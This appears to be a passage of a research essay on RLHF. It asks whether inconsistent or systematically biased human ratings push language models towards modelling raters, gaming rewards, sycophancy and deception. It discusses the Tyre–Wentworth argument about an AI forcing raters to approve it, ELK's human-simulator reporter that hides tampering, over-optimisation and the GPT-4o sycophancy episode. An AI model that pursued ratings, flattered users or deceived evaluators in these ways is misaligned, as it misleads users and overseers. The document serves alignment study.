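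The cycle of revisions can also involve a false belief if the user thinks that three accepted changes must have produced a better summary. One test is to tell users at the start that the third revision will bring back summary A. If they then refuse the offers, the chatbot's approval depended on their not knowing this, and training that reinforced the offers for that reason would be training deception. If they still accept, the chatbot is leading them through a cycle in their own preferences. Whether that can count as deception depends on whether there is a fact about which summary is "better" for someone with cyclic preferences that they could be wrong about.

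## Whether fitting contradictory labels requires a model of the rater

Under premise 3, a learner that fits contradictory judgments must represent what raters will approve of, not what is good. The reward model in the 70% cycle does not support this. It gives all three summaries the same score, predicts every pick badly, and stores nothing about the raters, because its input contains nothing about them. A learner with more information could predict the picks better, and storing facts about the raters would then help it do so.

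### Averages, individual picks and aims

Suppose raters compare an accurate summary of the beach-date post with the one that invents a three-year relationship. Half of the raters hurry and pick the false summary 80% of the time. The other half check the post and pick the false summary 20% of the time. Overall, raters pick each summary half the time.

A learner that sees only the two texts can do no better than predict 50%, which gives an average loss of 0.693 per pick. It needs no information about the raters to make this prediction, not even that there are two groups, because the opposing picks balance out.

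If the dataset also records how long each rater spent, the learner can predict an 80% chance that a quick rater picks the false summary and a 20% chance that a slow one does. The average loss then falls to 0.500. To do this, the learner has to store the fact that hurried raters tend to prefer the false summary. But it gains nothing if the times are missing from the data, or if hurried and careful raters choose alike. So a learner benefits from modelling raters only when the data include something about them that predicts their picks.

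One intermediate case is the reward model that Siththaranjan and colleagues trained to give each answer a range of scores. It can represent that people disagree about an answer without representing who disagrees or why.

A learner that stores facts about raters doesn't necessarily aim at high ratings. In this example, developers could train a policy on scores from the hurried raters, the careful raters or both groups pooled. The table shows how often the ideal policy writes the false summary if the penalty weight β is 0.2 and the starting model writes it 1% of the time.

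| Scores used in training | Score of the false summary relative to the accurate one | False summary's share of the policy's output |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried raters | +1.39 | 91% |
| All raters, pooled | 0 | 1% |
| Careful raters | −1.39 | 0.001% |

The first and last rows use the same information about raters. Developers who know that hurried raters miss the invention can discount those raters' picks, but they cannot do this with the pooled scores. Xu and colleagues similarly correct for reversed labels by estimating a separate flip rate for each pair. Modelling raters' errors can therefore help a learner recover quality, so even a learner that represents approval can do so without losing quality.

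For premise 4, a policy aims at high ratings if it chooses outputs by predicting how raters will score them. Training pushes every policy towards high scores, but a policy can also get them through habits, such as keeping summaries short, without predicting anything about raters. The two kinds of policy might behave identically until circumstances change, for example when a prompt shows that the rater cannot open the original post. A policy that aims at ratings then has a reason to start inventing details, while a policy with a habit of accuracy would carry on as before.

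### The case that training favours ratings

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023), the alignment writers Eli Tyre and John Wentworth discuss how an AI might come to aim for high ratings. Tyre starts from item 20 of "AGI Ruin", which is about the predictable errors human raters make. He accepts that a reward model trained on human ratings will be wrong in places, but he doesn't see why that would be catastrophic.

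Wentworth separates having a concept from aiming at it. Tyre imagines giving an AI a trillion examples of situations he would call happy, along with near misses such as a camping trip that people hated. Wentworth expects the AI to form a roughly human concept of happiness, even without labels. But the AI would aim at happiness only if some planning process inside it used that concept as its target, and he doesn't expect that.

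His reason is that the AI will also form a concept of the process that produces the ratings. Whenever the two concepts would lead the AI to different actions during training, the higher-rated action earns the higher reward, so training favours pursuing ratings over happiness in those cases.

Tyre objects that developers would penalise the most alarming ways of getting high ratings. For example, they could put the AI in a simulation where it can lock its raters into suits that force them to press the thumbs-up button, and give it a terrible score if it does. Wentworth replies that an AI with an accurate model of its training would avoid this in the simulation because the real raters, who are outside it, would mark it down. The penalty would therefore reinforce the pursuit of high ratings, which would give the AI a reason to use the suits on the real raters once it could reach them.

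Tyre also doubts that an AI would form the concept of "what gets rated highly" early enough for training to settle on it. An AI has no detailed model of its raters at the start of training, so penalties for stabbing, shooting and freezing people might first teach it something simpler, such as not to violate anyone's body. This might survive after the AI learns how the ratings work. Tyre recognises that his hope requires generalisation to stop at a convenient point. An AI that generalised too little might learn not to stab people with pine-handled knives but still use birch-handled ones, while too much generalisation would lead it to treat every penalty as evidence about the raters.

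Wentworth answers that a system is generally intelligent roughly to the extent that it plans with concepts and a model of the world, rather than relying on fixed urges. He expects early urges to matter less in AI than in people, especially if developers keep training a system after it becomes very capable. He concedes that the urges could matter more if the decisive gains in ability come after deployment. Tyre points out that GPT-4 seems fairly general, but guesses that it works more like a pile of overlapping rules of thumb. He concludes that Wentworth's argument is a good guess about superintelligence, but expects that things will probably turn out strange in ways he did not predict.

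This is hard to settle by reasoning about which strategy earns the most reward, because Tyre's doubt is about the order in which a system learns things. Inconsistent ratings do not obviously help either side, since random errors would make it harder to learn both the raters' quirks and the simple rules that Tyre hopes a system will learn first.

### Approximately right everywhere

Wentworth thinks an approximate reward model is safe if it is roughly right everywhere, with some leeway for outcomes that both the model and the true values rank very low. The danger he has in mind is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people optimise for it. He objects to the word "bias" because it suggests that human ratings are slightly off, when he thinks they are wildly wrong in many situations.

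Tyre offers a counterexample from his own life. At 20 he tried to maximise the pages he read per day, and he drifted towards lighter books. To him, the measure seems to have been imprecise all along, not just in unusual cases. But page counts may have been a fair measure for the books he was already reading and a bad one only for the books he switched to, in which case the example supports Wentworth.

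His standard helps explain why the number of contradictions is a poor guide to the danger. Random flips produce many contradictions but, with balanced comparisons, don't change the order of the scores. Raters who never contradict themselves but are badly wrong about 1% of outputs produce a reward model that fits almost perfectly and is unsafe on that 1%.

The dialogue does discuss inconsistent people. Wentworth notes that how happy people say they are during an activity doesn't match well with what they predict beforehand or remember later. He says queues may take up 95% of a day at a theme park but only about 30% of his memory of it. A visitor could therefore rate the day badly while queuing and well a week later. These ratings contradict each other in a predictable direction, so an AI trained on the later ratings could learn to provide days that people remember enjoying more than they did.

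Wentworth largely agrees with Tyre that the problem would go away if the raters were omniscient. The AI might still learn to want high ratings instead of happy people, because the training data would fit both goals equally well, but training would no longer favour wanting high ratings. Omniscient raters could still disagree about whether a summary should be short or complete. So in this argument, raters' errors are what push the AI towards wanting high ratings, and contradictions matter only if they reflect such errors.

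### Evidence from mislabelled digits

Zack M. Davis raises the most direct empirical objection in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), a fictional dialogue between the optimistic Simplicia and the pessimistic Doomimir. Simplicia finds it philosophically plausible that systematic errors in human ratings favour gaming the training process. But she points out that neural networks can learn even when most of their training labels are wrong, and asks why biased ratings wouldn't similarly cause only "a small performance reduction, rather than ... death".

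Her evidence is an older experiment on image recognition. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits after adding up to 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. About ten of the 100 random labels are right by chance, so the correct digit gets about 11 of the 101 labels and each wrong digit gets about ten. The best network still recognised 91% of digits in a correctly labelled test set.

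Rolnick and colleagues suggest an explanation that involves no model of the labellers. Updates from random labels push the network in different directions and roughly cancel out, while the slight surplus of correct labels keeps pushing it the same way. The network does need more data as the share of random labels grows. It took 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy with ten random labels per correct one, and 10,000 with 50. Priebe and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, later gave a theoretical account for errors spread evenly over the wrong labels. They found that certain networks tolerate such errors until the labels contain no information.

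This is strong evidence against the "must" in premise 3. The network learns to recognise digits even though the labels for any one digit contradict each other almost constantly. It has no way to learn who gave which label, and doesn't need to.

Davis's dialogue ends before Doomimir answers the question. In a comment below it, Wentworth gives item 20 as the standard answer, which is that human errors are systematic and so do not cancel out. But that answer needs to be more specific, because Rolnick and colleagues also tested systematic errors. With 20 noisy labels per correct one, they made some wrong digits more likely than others, including the digits that networks most often confuse with the right one. Accuracy stayed about as high as with evenly spread errors until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the correct one.

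Errors can thus be systematic and still do little harm, as long as the right answer remains the most common one for that kind of input. The experiment stopped where right and wrong labels were equally common, so it doesn't cover the cases that worry Wentworth, in which most raters give the wrong answer. When 80% of raters prefer the summary with the invented relationship, we should expect the learner to prefer it too. The experiment's label errors also depended only on the digit, not the particular image, whereas a rater's mistakes can depend on the details of a response.

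Digit recognition also differs from RLHF in two ways that make the 91% less reassuring than it looks. With ten possible labels, the errors are split between nine wrong digits, so the right digit can win with 11% of the labels, whereas the better of two summaries needs more than half. The network's answer is also counted as correct even if the right digit wins narrowly, but a policy's behaviour depends on the size of the score gap. If there were 100 random picks for every careful pick of summary B, B would get 51 picks out of 101 and score only 0.02 higher than A. With β = 0.2, the ideal policy would raise B's share from 50% to 52.5%.

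Davis's characters also disagree about the AI's aims. Doomimir accepts that an AI trained on text and human approval will contain a model of a nice person, because such a model helps predict what a nice person would write. But he sees no reason for that model to control the AI, just as your beliefs about what your boss wants don't control your brain. Simplicia replies that this assumes an agent that already has its own goals and consults the model, whereas a language model is itself the model.

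Doomimir's point that an AI can contain a model of nice people without being nice also implies that it can contain a model of raters without pursuing high ratings. So he also needs the claim that training rewards pursuing ratings. He does claim this, arguing that because raters make mistakes, the updates favour modelling the training process over adopting the goals that people intended.

Replying to Wentworth's comment, Davis cites a distinction that Paul Christiano drew in 2015 between two systems for labelling videos. One predicts which label a person would choose, and the other identifies what the video shows, roughly as a person would. If a video showed nothing but a written offer of $100 for the label "apple", the first system might give it that label. Davis agrees that it would be dangerous to build the first kind without realising it. But he thinks that whether training produces the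 first kind or the second is a complicated empirical question, which arguments about perfect maximisation do not settle.

### The two reporters

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turn this distinction into a precise problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. In their example, an AI controls a building that protects a diamond, and people watch through a camera. Part of the AI predicts what the camera will show if the AI takes certain actions. A thief might tamper with the camera so that the diamond still appears to be there. To predict that image, the AI has to contain information about the tampering. The developers therefore train an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in place.

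They train the reporter on simple situations where people are confident of the answers. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result. The direct translator puts the AI's own information about the diamond into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. When the tampering is too clever for people to detect, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator says it is safe.

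Even consistent and correct labels do not rule out the human simulator, because both reporters fit them equally well and it is not obvious which one training would find. If the labellers ever make a mistake, the human simulator fits better because it copies the mistake. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside, since they are already worried by the case where both reporters fit equally well.

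Their point about mistakes depends on the simulator being able to predict them. In each row of the table below, 10% of the labels are wrong, but the pattern of errors differs from row to row. The last two columns show how often each reporter's best answer matches the label.

| Pattern of errors | Do the labels contradict each other? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips on 10% of all answers | Yes | 90% | 90% |
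| Everyone is wrong about the same 10% of videos, which are dim | No | 90% | 100% |
| Half the labellers are wrong about the 20% of videos that are dim; the reporter cannot tell who is answering | Yes | 90% | 90% |
| The same, but the reporter can tell who is answering | Yes | 90% | 100% |

The simulator has the largest advantage in the second row, where the labels never contradict each other, and none in the first, where any labeller might contradict any other. Among the rows with contradictory labels, it has an advantage only in the last, because the reporter can identify which labeller makes the mistakes. If the reporters give probabilities instead of single answers, the simulator also gains something in the third row by being less confident about dim videos. The direct translator could learn to lower its confidence there too, but that confidence would reflect the labellers' doubts instead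 of the AI's own information.

Random slips alongside consistent mistakes reduce the simulator's advantage. On a video that fools every rater, the simulator matches every label and the translator matches none. If 20% of the labels are then flipped at random, the simulator matches 80% and the translator 20%, so the simulator's lead falls from 100 percentage points to 60. The lead disappears only when half the labels are flipped.

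Copying a mistake doesn't require simulating a person, either. In the second row, a reporter could work out the truth and then apply a simple rule, such as "if the video is dim, say that the diamond is there". This reporter and the simulator would both match every training label, so high accuracy on those labels can't show which one training has produced. But the simulator is much more dangerous in new situations, because it would also reproduce mistakes that people have not yet had a chance to make, while the rule would repeat only the kind of mistake in the training data.

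### Testing what a reward model has learned

The reversed-label experiments by Shen, Wu, Xu and their colleagues measured accuracy, scores and win rates. These measurements show whether a model reproduces errors, but not whether it stores anything about the people who made them.

A more informative experiment could use raters who stop reading halfway through each response. In the training data, the only errors in the second half would be wrong dates, which these raters miss. Researchers would test the reward model on responses with wrong names in the second half. If it had learned only that wrong dates in the second half don't matter, it would still penalise the wrong names. If it ignored the wrong names too, it might have learned that raters stop reading, or merely that the second half doesn't matter. To tell which, the researchers could add notes to some of the training data saying how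 far each rater read, and then attach the note "read to the end" to the responses with wrong names. A reward model that had learned how the amount raters read affects their choices should now penalise those responses.

The same design could test contradictory labels by having half the raters read everything and half stop midway. If the notes are missing, the reward model cannot tell the groups apart and should learn a weaker penalty for late errors. If the notes are present, it can fit the labels better by learning how the two groups differ. A positive result would show that the reward model had stored information about raters. Researchers would need a separate test of whether a policy trained on its scores aims for high ratings. They could tell the policy that its rater will read only the first half and check whether it makes more errors in the rest.

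## How optimisation selects for rating errors

Optimisation favours high-scoring outputs, including those whose scores are too high by mistake. Training can therefore reward a policy for outputs that benefit from rating errors, even if neither the reward model nor the policy stores anything about the raters.

### Quality, systematic error and random error

We can write the score that a reward model gives an output y as a sum:

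$$\hat r(y) = q(y) + s(y) + \varepsilon(y)$$

Here q is the output's true quality, s is systematic error, and ε is the random error that remains after fitting. True quality means the score raters would give if they knew the relevant facts and made no slips. For now we assume such a score exists, which is doubtful for a rater with cyclic preferences.

Suppose the beach-date summary with the invented relationship deserves 1 point, but its vivid detail adds 0.4 points to every judgment. Each judgment also has a random error of about 1 point. The average of 100 judgments will be about 1.4, give or take 0.1, and the average of 10,000 will be within about 0.01 of 1.4. Collecting more judgments reduces the random error in the average but doesn't remove the 0.4 points added by the vivid detail.

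Reward models are trained on far fewer than 10,000 judgments per output. The policy writes texts that nobody has rated, so their scores depend on a limited number of judgments of similar texts. Some random error therefore remains in almost every score, and optimisation favours texts whose errors raise their scores.

### Best-of-N selection

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose there is no systematic error, and that quality and random error both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The top-scoring response is probably good, but random error has probably also raised its score.

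| Responses drawn (N) | Score of the chosen response | Its true quality | Score with ten times the data | True quality with ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.08 | 0.98 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.85 | 1.68 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 2.46 | 2.23 |

Random errors average zero over all responses, but not over the chosen ones. With N = 16, half of the chosen response's score is error. With ten times as much data, the error variance falls to a tenth, and error makes up about 9% of the score.

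Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. If quality and error are independent, follow bell curves and average zero, the expected quality of an output with a given score is

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid \hat r] = \hat r \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}$$

Selecting for high scores favours both true quality and rating error, in proportion to how much each varies. True quality still rises with the score on average, unless the score is entirely error.

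Wu tested that extreme case with the smaller and larger reward models from the label-reversal experiment. For each of 200 prompts from Anthropic's dataset, a language model generated 64 responses, and Wu used each reward model to choose the best of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64. Wu then scored the choices with the reward model trained on the original labels. Selection with the original labels raised this score by 0.335 points, while selection with half the labels reversed raised it by almost nothing. The half-reversed model's own scores still kept rising as it chose from more responses.

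The rising scores are not very surprising, because the highest of 64 numbers is on average higher than the highest of 32, even if the numbers are random. But they do show that a developer cannot use the reward model's own scores to check whether optimisation is working. Wu found that statistical tests can detect when as few as 10% of labels are reversed, but these tests need either several reward models or one known to be clean.

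The judge in this experiment was also a reward model, and it learned from the same labels as the best-performing selector, which makes the 0.335 figure look better than it should. Wu also did not train a policy on the scores. Still, the result fits the decomposition well. Random reversals gave the model less basis for selecting answers but did not teach it to prefer bad ones. The share of test pairs on which the smaller model was confidently right fell from 39% to about zero, while the share on which it was confidently wrong did not grow.

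### Scaling laws for over-optimisation

In the table, more selection always improves true quality. With a real reward model, selection beyond some point can raise the score but lower true quality, which is called over-optimisation.

Gao and his colleagues at OpenAI measured this effect without paying people for large numbers of judgments. They replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these comparisons, then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the gold model's score. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

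The gold score followed a simple formula. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The gains in gold score were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

where a and b depend on the reward model and its data. For best-of-N selection, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b). If a were 1 and b were 0.25, the peak would be at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 responses. The researchers settled on the best-of-N formula with data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

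The labels in this experiment contained no contradictions, because the researchers always marked the response with the higher gold score as better. Over-optimisation therefore doesn't require inconsistent feedback. A reward model trained on a limited number of perfectly consistent comparisons still makes mistakes, and strong optimisation selects for them.

Gao and colleagues point out that the bell-curve formula cannot explain the fall in gold score. Either the errors follow some other pattern or something else causes the fall. Rare, very large errors would be enough to cause it. Suppose one response in a thousand is gibberish that the reward model scores above everything else. Best-of-10 selection returns gibberish 1% of the time, and best-of-1,000 selection 63% of the time.

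*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these methods well when GPT-4's verdicts replaced gold scores. Correcting for response length changed the trade-off but did not stop over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

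Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much the number of comparisons matters. They proved that, in a simplified model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\; K\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Allowing more divergence than about ln M gains nothing and risks over-optimisation. More data helps only slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of ln M by about 40%.

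A test of the formula used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. With consistent labels, the dependence on M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best gold score. In a second test, labels drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry formula differed from the consistent labels in 33.6% of cases. The same curve explained about 95% to 96% of the variation for the two smaller reward models. This is further evidence that random inconsistency slows learning without changing what the model learns, though no human raters took part.

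Aouad and colleagues mention two remedies from earlier research: lowering scores where the reward model is uncertain, and combining several reward models. Combining models should help most with errors that differ from one model to the next. If all the models learned from raters who like flattery, they will all over-score it, and so will their average.

### Why an over-scored output may mislead nobody

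An over-scored output benefits from a mistake in the reward model that people need not share. For example, one response in the table scores 2.50 but deserves 1.25. If a developer shows it to raters, they will on average judge it to be worth 1.25, because the extra score came from chance errors in earlier judgments of other texts, not from any rater's false belief about this response.

In the OpenAI experiment, the gold model stands in for the raters, so a falling gold score means that the simulated raters would rate the outputs lower. If anything, this is evidence that the policy fails to fool its raters. A policy that had learned to fool them would keep its ratings high while the quality of its outputs fell. The experiment could not detect this because it uses the gold score as the true measure of quality.

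Developers can distinguish reward model errors from rater errors by collecting new human judgments of the policy's outputs. If raters score the outputs much lower than the reward model does, the error was in the reward model, and training on the new judgments will tend to correct it. If the scores match but a careful fact-check lowers them, the raters share the error, and more judgments from the same raters will only repeat it.

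A summary that raters score too highly may contain a false statement that someone believes. But if luck raised the score, the statement is an error rather than deception.

### How a lean in the ratings becomes a drift in behaviour

Systematic error works differently because it favours the same kind of output every time. The best-studied example is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated or implied view even when it is wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how a bias in raters' choices leads to sycophantic behaviour.

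In one of their examples, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think it can. One response agrees, and another explains that muscle cannot turn into fat. Let g be 1 for a response that agrees with the false belief and 0 for one that corrects it.

Recall that the ideal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by w = exp(r/β) and then rescales. Its rate of agreement is therefore the starting model's average of g × w, divided by the average of w. Subtracting the starting rate, which is the average of g, leaves

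$$P_{\text{trained}}(\text{agree}) - P_{\text{start}}(\text{agree}) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{start}}\big(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

The covariance on the right measures whether the starting model's agreeing responses tend to score higher than its other responses. Training increases agreement if they do and reduces it if they tend to score lower. When the penalty is heavy, the change is roughly Cov(g, r)/β, the covariance of agreement with the score itself, divided by the penalty weight.

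Suppose raters prefer agreeing answers to corrections 60% of the time, and all answers of the same kind have the same score. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives a score gap of ln(60/40), or 0.41. With β = 0.2, w is 7.59 for an agreeing answer and 1 for a correction. If the starting model agrees half the time, the average of w is 4.30 and the covariance is 1.65. Agreement therefore rises by 1.65/4.30, or 38 percentage points, to about 88%.

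| Agreement before training | Agreement after training |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 7% |
| 10% | 46% |
| 50% | 88% |
| 90% | 99% |

A modest preference among raters has become a strong tendency in the policy, and that preference has the largest effect where the starting model was undecided. Randomly reversing 20% of the raters' choices would weaken the tendency, as it did for the invented relationship, and agreement would rise from 50% to only 77%.

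Shapira and colleagues also asked which features of raters' choices bias the scores. Only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one matter, and the bias depends on the average of their log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the chance that the agreeing response wins. This average can be negative even when agreeing responses win more than half the time. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so fawning that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing responses then win 54% of comparisons, but their average score is 0.09 below that of a correction.

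Average scores determine whether agreement rises or falls only when the penalty, β, is very heavy. With β = 20, agreement falls slightly. With β = 0.2, the policy drops the fawning responses but keeps the other agreeing ones, and agreement rises from 50% to 87%. A developer who checked only average scores would expect training to reduce sycophancy in both cases.

These results assume that the scores can reproduce the raters' percentages. Shapira and colleagues give an example where they cannot, because three of the four responses form a preference cycle. The raters lean towards agreement by 0.32 on the log-odds measure, but the best-fitting scores are on average about 0.07 higher for the corrections. In this case the inconsistency kept the reward model from learning the raters' bias. Other cycles could equally exaggerate a bias, so inconsistency is not a reliable safeguard.

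### Tests and a proposed correction

To see how often real reward models favour agreement with the user, the researchers used questions from public tests of factual knowledge. They added a hint of the user's opinion, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt, a language model was told to agree with the user in 64 responses and to be accurate in another 64. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the responses.

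Agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, with similar results for all three reward models. Corrections scored higher on most prompts, so the bias towards agreement is far from universal. The comparison is also a little rough because the two sets of instructions may have produced differences in style as well as content, as the researchers acknowledge. Some prompts also contain no false belief to correct, such as one where the user guesses that the model's favourite colour is blue.

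Next, the researchers split the prompts by which kind of response had scored higher and applied best-of-N selection to fresh responses from another model. As N grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and decreased on the others. This was expected, because they used the same reward model to split the prompts and select the responses, but it confirms that the direction measured on one model's responses carries over to another's. The second model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning, though one pair of models is weak evidence.

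Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any response that agrees with a false belief:

$$\lambda = \beta \ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

Here m₁ and m₀ are the starting model's averages of exp(r/β) over agreeing and correcting responses, and the penalty is zero if m₁ is smaller than m₀. In the 60–40 example, λ is 0.2 × ln 7.59, or 0.41. The penalty cancels the score gap, so agreement stays at 50%. The paper proves that, among all policies no more sycophantic than the starting model, the policy trained with this penalty is closest to the one that training would otherwise produce.

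They did not test the penalty, but they cite earlier work in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. Even with the penalty, a model that agreed with false beliefs half the time before training will still do so afterwards. The developer also needs a program that detects agreement, and optimisation may exploit that program's errors too. Above all, someone has to know which of the users' beliefs are false, and raters who knew that might not have preferred the agreeing answer in the first place.

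### Evidence that raters favour agreement

The most cited evidence about human raters is a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. According to Shapira and colleagues, it found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. This preference for agreement doesn't by itself show that raters were fooled, because the comparison holds truthfulness fixed.

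Raters might favour agreement because it feels supportive, even when they know the user is wrong. Or they might share the user's mistake and think the false answer is correct. Deception requires a false belief, and the rater holds one only in the second case. In the first, the rater knowingly rewards an answer that may mislead the user.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, because the rater then always shares the prompt writer's misconceptions. The conjecture would apply to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in a chatbot, where users rate answers to their own questions.

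Cheng (2026) takes a more pessimistic view in the position paper *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*. Cheng argues that a question like "which response is better?" reduces many qualities to one choice, in which agreement with the user becomes a stand-in for quality. If so, no amount of preference data could remove the problem. Cheng recommends asking raters what is wrong with a response instead.

Cheng is right that more data of the same kind doesn't reduce a systematic error. But the claim that comparisons inevitably favour agreement is hard to reconcile with reward models that scored corrections higher on 60% to 70% of prompts. Asking raters to mark errors wouldn't always help, because a rater who believes that muscle turns into fat would mark the accurate answer as wrong.

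### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had combined to make GPT-4o more sycophantic. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, the company said it had focused too much on short-term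 feedback and called the resulting answers "overly supportive but disingenuous".

An example with invented numbers shows how changing the weights of the signals can change which answer earns the higher reward. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 points below a frank one, while user ratings score it 0.4 points above. If user ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the flattering answer scores 0.16 points lower overall, and with β = 0.2 the policy's rate of flattery falls from 50% to 31%. If they make up half, the flattering answer scores 0.05 points higher and the rate rises from 50% to 56%. The signals contradict each other equally in both cases. In OpenAI's account, too, the trouble began when one signal lost influence, and the conflict between the signals had previously done some good.

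OpenAI's checks before the launch mostly looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company launched it because of the positive results from users. Such a trial is a poor test for sycophancy because it measures the same kind of approval that the new signal rewarded. If users consistently enjoy flattery, a larger trial would only have made the company more confident.

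The case is evidence that consistently biased ratings can change a widely used model, although OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up data. It is weaker evidence of deception. Undeserved praise fits the definition of deception if users press thumbs-up because they believe the praise, but a user who is angry and enjoys having the anger validated may not believe anything false.

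### Framing and the strongest form of the argument

A defender of the original argument can still claim that inconsistencies are exploitable when they depend on what the policy writes. Framing is the clearest example, since people judge the same fact differently when the wording changes.

Suppose raters compare an answer about an operation with a rival answer whose wording is fixed. They prefer the answer 60% of the time when it mentions a "90% survival rate" and 40% of the time when it mentions a "10% mortality rate". Averaged over the two wordings, they are split 50–50, so someone who looked only at the content might conclude that they were guessing. But the survival wording scores 0.41 above the rival and the mortality wording 0.41 below. With β = 0.2, a policy that started out using both equally often will use the survival wording 98% of the time after training. The effect would cancel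 out only if the wording kept varying at random, and training reduces that variation.

Wu describes an old psychology experiment in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. Developers can turn even a position effect this strong into random error by shuffling the order of the responses, but they can't randomise the wording without rewriting the policy's answers.

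Models that serve as raters may be vulnerable to a cruder version of this. Wu had language models choose between two responses, then told them the other was much better and asked them to reconsider. Across the thirteen models with usable data, the median model switched 91.4% of the time. The pressure came from the experimenter, so we still need to test whether a policy could get the same effect by praising its own answer. If it could, training could reinforce that self-praise.

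This version of the argument describes a real danger, but the danger comes from systematic error. The policy can learn how raters respond to the wording because their response is predictable from the text. The reward model can fit the majority preferences without contradiction, because the two wordings are different outputs and a single ranking can place the "survival" version above the rival and the "mortality" version below it. The preferences look contradictory only to someone who knows that the two phrases mean the same thing.

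Sycophancy has the same structure. Raters who favour agreement will approve of "yes" when the user believes yes and "no" when the user believes no. These ratings conflict if they are read as opinions about muscle and fat, but they are all predicted by the simple rule that raters approve of answers that match the user's belief.

A policy gains most from errors that a rater makes every time, because occasional errors would act like randomly flipped ratings and shrink its advantage. Errors caused by facts the rater cannot see are consistent in this way, since the rater would reach the same wrong answer after looking at the same evidence again.

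Exploiting a framing effect does not always involve deception. "90% survival rate" and "10% mortality rate" can both be true, and they describe the same odds. If a rater approves of an answer because the first phrase makes the operation seem safer than it is, training reinforces a misleading choice of words. But she may still prefer that phrase once she knows the two are equivalent, perhaps because it is kinder to a frightened patient, and then the policy has learned something about good writing.

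## Deception when evaluators cannot see everything

Lang and colleagues make the clearest case that evaluators' blind spots cause deception. Their example is a rater who has fixed values but sees only a software assistant's log.

### Apparent value and true value

Let G(s) be the value of a complete run s to the rater if she knew everything that happened. She sees only the log, o(s), and forms a belief about which runs could have produced it. If B(s′ | o) is the probability she gives to run s′ after seeing log o, the run's apparent value is

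$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid o(s)\big)\, G(s')$$

The rater compares runs by their apparent value, G_obs, with the usual Boltzmann errors. Standard RLHF treats her choices as if she had seen everything, so with unlimited comparisons it learns G_obs (up to a constant) instead of the true value, G, and then trains the policy to increase G_obs.

Lang and colleagues measure how far the rater is wrong about a run with two errors, at least one of which is always zero:

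$$E^+(s) = \max\big(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)\big) \qquad E^-(s) = \max\big(0,\; G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s)\big)$$

E⁺ is the overestimation error and E⁻ the underestimation error. Averaged over a policy's runs, they define two failures relative to a reference policy, here the one with the highest true value:

- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher overestimation error than the reference policy and a higher apparent value.
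- Overjustification: the policy has a lower underestimation error than the reference policy and a lower true value.

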